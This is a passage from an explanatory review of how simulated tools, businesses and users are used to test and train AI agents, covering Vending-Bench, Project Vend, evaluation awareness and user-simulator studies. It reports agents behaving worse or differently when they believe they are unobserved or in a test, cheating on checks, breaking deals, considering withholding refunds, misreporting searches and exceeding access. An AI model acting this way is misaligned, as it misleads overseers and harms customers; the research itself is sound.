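The most harmful replies may be those that report success when the real tool would have returned an error. Suppose an agent has to cancel an order. It can guess the order number from the conversation, which works 60% of the time in reality, or look it up, which works 70% of the time because the longer attempt sometimes runs out of steps. After a wrong guess, the real system returns an error and the attempt fails. The simulator instead confirms the cancellation in a fraction q of these cases, and the judge accepts it. The simulated success rate for guessing is then

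0.6 + 0.4q,

which is higher than 0.7 once q exceeds 0.25. With q = 0.3, guessing succeeds in 72% of simulated attempts. Training would then favour guessing, raising the simulated score by 2 points while the real one falls by 10. If looking up the number had an advantage of only 2 points in reality, a q of just over 0.05 would be enough to reverse the order.

A judge that reads only the record can't correct this, because the record includes the false confirmation. In a replica shop, a program would check the database and find that the order was still active. Simia is especially vulnerable because o4-mini both writes the replies and grades the attempt. Lyu and colleagues also use one model for both jobs, but they give it a list of subgoals and forbidden actions to check.

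Simulators report false successes more often for some tools than for others. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned GTM to predict whether programs for graphics processors would compile, and compared its predictions with the actual results. About 6% of the programs it predicted would compile did not. In Zuo and colleagues' terminal tests, the larger model failed to give a suitable error in about 22% of the cases that called for one. Some of those replies may have contained the wrong error rather than a false success, but an agent that learned from them would still be unprepared for the message a real terminal gives.

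## Do agents behave the same in a simulated setting and a real one?

Few studies run a language-model agent in both a simulation and the real setting it imitates. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has come closest to doing this for long-running work. It simulated a vending-machine business, then helped set up a real shop in the office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### A simulated vending machine

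*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, and charges it $2 a day. The agent has to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and a run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

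A formula simulates customers' purchases. For each product, the language model GPT-4o chooses a reference price, the daily sales at that price, and an elasticity, meaning how strongly sales respond to price. If a drink sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20% cuts sales by 30%, to 7 cans. The program also adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. GPT-4o also writes the suppliers' emails, using information from the web about real wholesalers.

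Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, followed by o3-mini with $907. One person tried the task for five hours and finished with $844. Claude's worst run ended at $476 without a single sale. It treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine, and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Other models also failed by misjudging a delivery and then abandoning the job.

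### A real shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for the company's staff in San Francisco for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and Claude bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost. That caused the sharpest fall in the shop's worth. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into discount codes, lower prices and free items, including a cube. After one pointed out that a 25% discount for employees made little sense when almost every customer was an employee, Claude announced a plan to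 end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula for daily sales | Anthropic staff who could message the agent |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o, using facts about real wholesalers | Andon Labs staff, without Claude's knowledge |
| Restocking | A second agent with its own tools | Andon Labs staff |
| Runs | Five per model | One |
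| Typical failures | Misjudging deliveries, then giving up | Selling below cost and granting discounts |

Customers in Vending-Bench never ask for discounts, so the benchmark could not have revealed Claude's tendency to grant them. It did show that an agent can become incoherent during a long run, and something similar happened in the real shop. Claude invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

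These results don't measure the sim-to-real gap, because Backlund and Petersson tested an older Claude model with different tools, and a single shop can't show how much results vary from month to month. Anthropic also concedes that its employees were not typical customers. They immediately tried to make Claude misbehave, so ordinary customers would probably have been easier to serve.

### Later shops and a harder simulation

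Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), reported much better results. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business, which expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it was instructed to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80% but approved requests for leniency eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, while its staff were growing tired of asking for deals, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

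The agents remained easy to fool. They were ready to sign a kind of onion contract that is illegal in the US, until an employee told them about the law. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that another machine went to the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where people quickly manipulated it.

Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench 2 using lessons from real deployments. According to Epoch AI, the new version simulates a year of business and adds suppliers who work against the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and even the best models earn a small fraction of that. Yet Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubts humans could do much better than current agents, apparently referring to real vending machines. Both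 claims could be true, because the $63,000 is an estimate of what the simulator's rules allow and may be far more than any real machine could earn.

Larger businesses have done worse. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reports that a San Francisco store run by Claude models took in $17,194 between March 4 and June 22, 2026, and spent $15,744 just to run the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 at a café in Stockholm, before fixed costs. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an order for 120 eggs, although the café had no stove.

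GPT-5.5 seemed to do better than Gemini after taking over the café, but Gemini had managed the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand. GPT-5.5 also concluded that the café's opening hours were ideal because nobody had bought anything outside them, a mistake that is hard to spot from sales records.

Scores from a simulated business are repeatable but can be hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2. Petersson attributes this to Anthropic dropping some training in business skills. The San Francisco store used both models in turn, but results from one store under changing conditions can't confirm the difference.

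### When an agent recognises a test

Business simulations have also produced troubling behaviour. Claude Opus 5 earned an average of $11,182 in a simulated contest between three agents with competing vending machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its rivals. It might treat real rivals differently. Petersson describes a run in which another model, Claude Fable 5, considered withholding a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

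Even if a simulated customer's request matches a real one word for word, the result may be a poor guide to how the agent treats real customers. Anything that reveals that the interaction is a test is part of what the agent observes, so its policy can respond to it. The simulation lemma compares a policy's behaviour in the same states in both environments, but a clue that appears only in tests puts the agent in states that never occur in deployment, however accurately the simulator predicts what follows.

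Suppose an agent withholds 10% of the refunds it owes when it treats a customer as real, and 1% when it treats the exchange as a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%,

while real customers would miss out on about 10% of their refunds. An agent that reasons as Fable 5 did would err in the other direction and look worse in the test than in a real shop. Knowing how often an agent recognises tests therefore doesn't tell a developer whether its score is too high or too low.

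Agents can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, so actions that would have been harmless in the intended test affected real systems.

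### Measuring recognition

Researchers usually call an agent's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. One way to measure it is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) cites Needham and colleagues (2025) as earlier work of this kind. Another way is to read the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

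Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also counted *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how the agent is overseen. The second row of the table shows simulated conversations they built from real ones.

| Source of the transcripts | Separate model calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning includes metagaming |
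|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated from real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The two methods measure different things. The separate model had instructions to look for a test, so its answers show what GPT-5.2 could work out if asked, which may be more than it noticed while working. It relied largely on obvious clues of format, such as exam-style questions. Reading the reasoning has the opposite weakness, because an agent may recognise a test without writing so. (SWE-bench measures skill rather than alignment, so the zero in its row is no surprise.)

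Asking a model whether a single transcript is a test also produces false alarms. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real programming sessions as tests. They prefer to show a judge model one real transcript and one from a test, and ask which is real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript as the real one, and it would be 50% if the judge were guessing.

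Developers now also check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

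Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports the same trend in Chinese models, which went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

An agent can say that a customer looks simulated and still pay the refund. In its published principles, Anthropic allows Claude to flag a suspected test but tells it to act as if the consequences may be real. Counting suspicious remarks therefore can't show whether behaviour changed. The 43% figure is more informative because it covers only cases where the judge linked recognition to a choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

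To estimate that effect, an experiment must change how much a task looks like a test and little else. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempted agents to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
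|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This is direct evidence that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told it is being tested. It is also relevant to Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. But the evidence comes from one environment, chosen because the line seemed likely to have a clear effect there, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it find the clues itself. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a flawed programming task that nobody had built as a trap. That is consistent with the model cheating rarely elsewhere partly because it recognises the traps.

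Kissane and colleagues instead made tests more realistic, using Petri, a program in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools for another model, the agent. In each scenario, the agent had instructions to fix a program so that it passed an impossible check, and not to alter the check. Giving Petri real system prompts, tool descriptions and code raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating didn't change significantly, and the older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, with wide margins of error.

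The lack of a clear effect may mean those models behaved the same in both settings. But the judge could still pick out the test in about two thirds of pairs, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which setting it is in. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also responded very differently to the same sentence, so results from older models are weak evidence about newer ones.

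### Building tests from real usage

Williams and colleagues used real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, instead of invented scenarios. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Graders counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and these counts served as forecasts. After the model's release, the same graders checked its real conversations.

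As the table of recognition rates shows, these simulated conversations looked no more like tests than real ones did. When a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts had a smaller error than assuming no change in only 11 of the 20 categories, and they were not better on average.

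The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. If that software had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A simulator can therefore get the rates wrong even when its conversations look real to the agent.

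Tools make this harder because their replies depend on files and services outside the conversation. The team used a language model to write the tools' replies for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. That rose to 49.5% when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, and past replies from the same tool, and had read-only access to network services.

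Petersson applies a similar idea to whole businesses, by copying an agent with its real history and simulating what happens next. A radio station run by Gemini had once played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. To estimate how likely that was, Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Zero in 25 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. Petersson reports that copied agents show much less sign of recognising a simulation, especially in the first few turns. After that, more and more of the history has to come from the simulator.

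Real usage helps least with rare, dangerous situations, since it contains few of them. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Developers have to invent such cases, and the situation can reveal that it is a test. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which an agent learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Using real prompts and code alone left the realism win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Their judge was also more likely to mistake real conversations for tests when those conversations involved harmful requests.

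## How closely do simulated users behave like people?

A test conversation can look real to the agent even if the customer in it behaves unlike any real customer. Most tests of customer-service agents use a *user simulator*, usually a general-purpose language model, to play the customer. In 2026, two research teams replaced the simulator with people to see how much the agent's score would change.

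Both teams used τ-bench, where the reward of 1 or 0 depends on the final database and on what the agent told the customer. It has 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 at a simulated airline. In one task, the simulated customer is told to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, hear the price of every option and take the most expensive. The customer affects the reward through what it reveals, when it reveals it and what it agrees to, though it doesn't grade the agent.

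### 451 people in the simulator's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play customers. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. They read the customer's instruction, chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and filled in a questionnaire. The team then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 language models playing the customer.

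The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%. That is about 14 points higher than with people, but the typical gap is smaller.

Zhou and colleagues think the simulated customers were too easy to serve. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
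|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Include a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer typed only the name and postcode. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave both in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, the conversation got stuck on the wrong flight booking. The person typed "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to another request.

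Outside customer service, simulators also tend to ask for everything at once. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones, all about planning trips or meals, choosing gifts, or learning a skill. People more often worked through a plan step by step, whereas simulators, except when choosing gifts, more often requested a complete plan at the start.

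### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. If a behaviour has frequency M in the simulator and H in people, its score is

100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the frequencies match. GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48 and its short messages about 7. The index averages such scores within each of four areas of behaviour, adds a part for questionnaire ratings and a part for task outcomes, and takes the average of all six.

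The last part uses a *calibration error*. The team groups the tasks by difficulty and, for each group, finds the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. It then averages the sizes of these differences, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 12 percentage points gives a score of 88. The table shows the score for each part for DeepSeek-V3.1 (the best simulator) and for groups of people compared with one another.

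| Part of the index | Examples of what it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much detail comes in each message, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings | Answers to the questionnaire | 74.3 | 97.4 |
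| Task outcomes | The agent's success at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| **Index** | | **76.0** | **92.7** |

People score 92.7 rather than 100 because two groups of people also differ, so 92.7 is a more realistic target for a simulator.

Most of DeepSeek-V3.1's shortfall comes from style and ratings. On task outcomes, it is less than four points below people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an index of only 60.3, but its calibration error is 8.1 points, the same as for people. A developer who only wants to estimate success rates might prefer Claude, even though its messages are less realistic. The behaviour scores are rough, since they mostly come from counting words and phrases. For example, the "reaction to errors" part counts every frustrated message, whether or not the agent has made an error.

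Asking a simulator to act more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors, then tested it on 50 tasks. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and it expressed less emotion. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. The study tested only one such prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still help.

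### When the customer and the program disagree

Zhou and colleagues also used the questionnaire to compare τ-bench's reward with participants' judgements. Participants judged 70.6% of the runs that earned no reward to be successful, and 33% of the runs that earned a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

This doesn't mean that the program was wrong 70.6% of the time. The two scores measure different things, and a company may care about both. A participant may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's policy, or fail to notice that the agent changed the wrong item. Conversely, an agent that correctly refuses a request can earn a reward of 1 without giving the customer what they wanted.

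Some of the program's answers are wrong, though. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving out those with faults such as incorrect answer keys, ambiguous instructions or travel dates that have passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing earns the reward on 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, because those tasks require the database to stay unchanged. The latest version of Yao and colleagues' test, τ³-bench, corrects many of the original tasks, but both studies with people used the older tasks.

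Zhou and colleagues gave people and simulators the same tasks, so these faults affect both success rates, though not necessarily equally. For example, if a person gives up halfway through a task that requires no change to the database, the agent can still earn the reward.

### Results in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri et al.) first tested how much the choice of simulator matters. It kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, each averaged over three runs. A company that compared two agents using different simulated customers could therefore mistake a difference between the customers for one between the agents.

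The team then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 participants. The US groups were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). To choose tasks, the team ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks.

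| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all US participants, the success rate was 45.2% and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The difference between the US dialect groups was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but the older AAVE group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were not significant.

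The study doesn't establish that dialect caused the lower success rate, because the two US groups also differed in race. The agent took the right action with the wrong details more often for AAVE speakers (39.0% of tasks against 25.2%), which could reflect misunderstandings by either the agent or the speakers.

The calibration errors add little evidence about the two groups beyond their success rates. The simulated success rate was 50% by design, because the team chose equal numbers of tasks at each level. If the agent succeeds with a group only 39.4% of the time, that group's calibration error must be at least about 10 points, however well the simulator matches the pattern across tasks. In practice, though, a single simulated success rate still doesn't show that some customers will get worse service.

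### How much of the calibration error is chance?

Five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty well. If the agent completes a task 20% of the time with a simulated customer, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the study would then count the task as 0%. Another five runs would probably include a success. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme when measured again.

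Suppose that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Tasks with no successes in five runs then have an average true rate of about 14%, and tasks with five successes have one of about 86%. Even if the simulator behaved exactly like people, sorting the tasks this way would produce a calibration error of

(14.3 + 8.6 + 2.9 + 2.9 + 8.6 + 14.3) / 6 = 8.6 points,

before adding any chance variation in the results with people. That is more than half of the 15.1 points for US participants.

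Regression to the mean doesn't explain everything. On the 0% tasks, the agent succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time, about 17 points more than this calculation predicts. On the 60% tasks, it succeeded 39.0% of the time, about 18 points less than predicted. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of either difference. Regression to the mean also can't explain the gap between the dialect groups, because both groups did tasks from the same set of 18.

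Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks after telling the simulator to be less polite, and 11 moved to a different difficulty level. They took this as a sign that the estimates are sensitive to the prompt. However, if the true rates are spread evenly, repeating the five runs with the original prompt would also move about 11 tasks on average, so the result is not evidence that the new prompt mattered.

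Zhou and colleagues' calibration errors are less vulnerable to this problem because the team measured each task's difficulty as the average over all their simulators and also compared groups of people with one another. The comparison between people shows how large an error to expect without any simulator. That error was 8.1 points, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was 11.9, which is 3.8 points higher.

### Playing a customer and being one

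The participants in both studies were pretending to be customers, so a difference between them and a simulator isn't always an error in the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the people's mistakes may have come from misreading the instructions. Real customers can be vague or change their minds, but they don't learn what they want from written instructions. A simulator that follows the instructions more exactly than a participant may therefore be more realistic in that respect.

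Simulators make mistakes too. For τ²-bench, the successor to Yao and colleagues' test, annotators checked conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. They found simulator errors in 40% of the retail conversations and 47% of the airline ones, and in 12% and 13% respectively, the errors made the task impossible. In one example from *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulator should try Thursday when Wednesday is full but asks for Friday. Such errors make the agent look worse, but the simulators' cooperative manner makes it look better, so an overall success rate close to the one with people could result from these two effects offsetting each other.

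Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, raises a different objection to role-playing. The instruction tells a participant what to want, whereas real customers can lose interest and leave. Chen therefore used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points, a simulator received the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

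On average, the simulator's messages were too keen by 0.09 points for customers who later bought and by 0.40 points for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Telling the simulator it could be bored or impatient cut its average error to about a fifth of its original size, but most of the difference between buyers and non-buyers remained. Chen concludes that better prompts won't fix the problem.

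That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show a difference between buyers and non-buyers. Suppose that after the same conversation, half of customers say "not now" and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and buy. A simulator that gives each reply half the time is accurate. Yet its replies will look too keen when compared only with those of non-buyers and too reluctant when compared only with those of buyers, because the conversation doesn't show which kind of customer it is simulating. Better evidence against the simulator is that its replies were too keen on average, an error that the prompt greatly reduced.

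Chen's method also can't measure how often customers leave without replying, because it compares messages only at points where the real customer replied. And buying a matchmaking service is a different kind of decision from returning an air purifier. Most people who contact a shop about a return already want to make one, so customers losing interest is probably less of a problem for τ-bench than for tests of sales agents.

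### Do stronger models make better simulators?

Greater general ability doesn't reliably make a model better at playing a user. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the index rose from 62.1 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but fell from 74.7 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, less than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. Stronger models have appeared since, so the order may have changed.

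Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, suggest that the cause is how developers train these models. An assistant learns to be clear, complete and accommodating, but users are often vague and stubborn, and they stop when they have what they need. In one test, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to that role in only 39% of cases and answered its own question in most of the others. The smaller GPT-4o-mini kept to the role in 80%.

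More information about a particular user can help a simulator behave like that person. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got help from nine language models with a mathematics problem or a piece of writing. The participants chose the problem or topic and rated the assistant afterwards. GPT-4o then simulated each user, first with only basic information about the task and later with a profile of that person's habits, such as message length and how they gave feedback.

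| Measure | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message in mathematics (people: 15.5) | 89.5 | 23.5 |
| Correlation with people's ratings in mathematics | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Correlation with people's ratings in writing | 0.55 | 0.70 |

These are rank correlations across 27 combinations of assistant and type of task. A language model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. When it rated the original conversations with people, its ratings correlated with those people's ratings at 0.83 and 0.89, so the profiles brought the simulations fairly close to the best this method could achieve. A simulated mathematics conversation cost 9 cents, and one with a person cost $5.33.

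The correlations would probably be lower for new users, because each profile came from the conversation the simulator had to reproduce. If a poor tutor made a student ask for repeated explanations, the profile could describe the student as someone who often asks for clarification, and the simulation would include some of the tutor's failure from the start. The profiles still worked where Zhou and colleagues' prompt failed, perhaps because each profile described one person, while the prompt called for several human habits at once.

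### Models trained to imitate users

Naous and colleagues trained a model, *UserLM*, to write the user's side of a conversation. They took 384,336 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted. UserLM learned to predict the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from a model already trained as an assistant.

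The larger version, UserLM-8b, imitated several user habits well. Its opening messages were as varied as people's, and it kept to the user's role in 94% of the multiple-choice tests. An AI-text detector rated its messages 80% likely to be human-written, on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and at most 3% for those from assistants playing users. It scored 64 out of 100 for ending conversations at the right point, while the assistants scored between 1 and 15.

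Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower score as more realistic, but no people did these tasks, so the score with real users could be closer to either figure. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the original task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also added far more demands of its own, such as a particular name for a function. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but a simulator that does so too often makes the assistant look worse than it is.

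Zhou and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect this. On τ-bench, UserLM-8b had an index of only 62.0, and the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. UserLM-8b included 4.8 names, numbers or codes per message, compared with people's 2.6, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. The agent also succeeded less often with three other models trained for role-play or human-like behaviour than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. UserLM had learned from general summaries of what users wanted, whereas a τ-bench customer has to keep track of exact order numbers and fallback choices.

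Another approach is to train a simulator by reinforcement learning to score well on realism. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) does this for customer-service calls, using some of the same scoring rules for training and final evaluation. The simulator could therefore learn to get higher scores from the judge without becoming more realistic, as Qwen-AgentWorld did when it inserted reassuring phrases. People checked 500 samples for each measure and largely agreed with the judge, which makes this less likely. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) found that agreement between its judge and human reviewers depends on how different the simulations are. The judge chose the same simulation as a human reviewer in 97.4% of pairs when its scores differed by at least three points, but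 in only 80.5% when they differed by one.

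## What do agents learn when simulated users train them?

In a test, a simulated customer who is too easy to serve only makes the agent's score too high. In training, the agent adapts to that customer. Developers usually repeat four steps:

1. The simulated user receives a goal that the agent can't see, such as returning an air purifier, and writes the first message.
2. The user and the agent take turns until the user ends the conversation or it reaches a length limit.
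3. The simulated user, a separate judge model or a program scores the conversation.
4. A training algorithm compares the scores of several conversations about the same task and makes the agent more likely to reply as it did in the better ones.

The simulated user determines which situations the agent practises in, and sometimes which replies earn a reward. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues that common training methods already contain a kind of simulated user. In training from human feedback, a *reward model* learns to predict which replies people prefer, so it stands in for their judgement without taking part in the conversation.

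### Asking for everything at once

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues studied this kind of training in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), long before language models could play users. To book a flight, their agent needed the departure city, destination, date and time. It lost a point for every turn and earned 20 for a completed booking. The team built three statistical user models from 697 recorded conversations. The simplest chose each reply based on how often people had given it after the agent's last action. The most detailed also kept track of the user's goal.

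For testing, the team used a different score with a maximum just under 200. The policy trained with the simplest user averaged 129.9 when tested with that same user, but 62.9 with the most detailed one. The best hand-written system had averaged 108.2 with real people. The policy had learned to say things like "You're flying to London" and wait for a reply. In the recordings, people replied to turns that included such statements, but the simplest model couldn't learn that people often don't respond to the statement alone. The most detailed user stayed silent, so the policy wasted turns.

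*Cross-simulator testing*, which means testing an agent with simulators it didn't train with, can reveal this kind of exploitation. In *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation* (2010), Keizer, Gasic and colleagues instead evaluated a simulator, partly by the quality of the policies it trained.

The test misses flaws that all the simulators share. The three policies that Schatzmann and colleagues trained all opened by asking for all four details at once, while the hand-written systems asked for 24% to 43% of the missing details at a time. None of the simulated users objected. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real users to be misunderstood more often or hang up, but they didn't test the policies with people.

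### Shoppers learned from sales records

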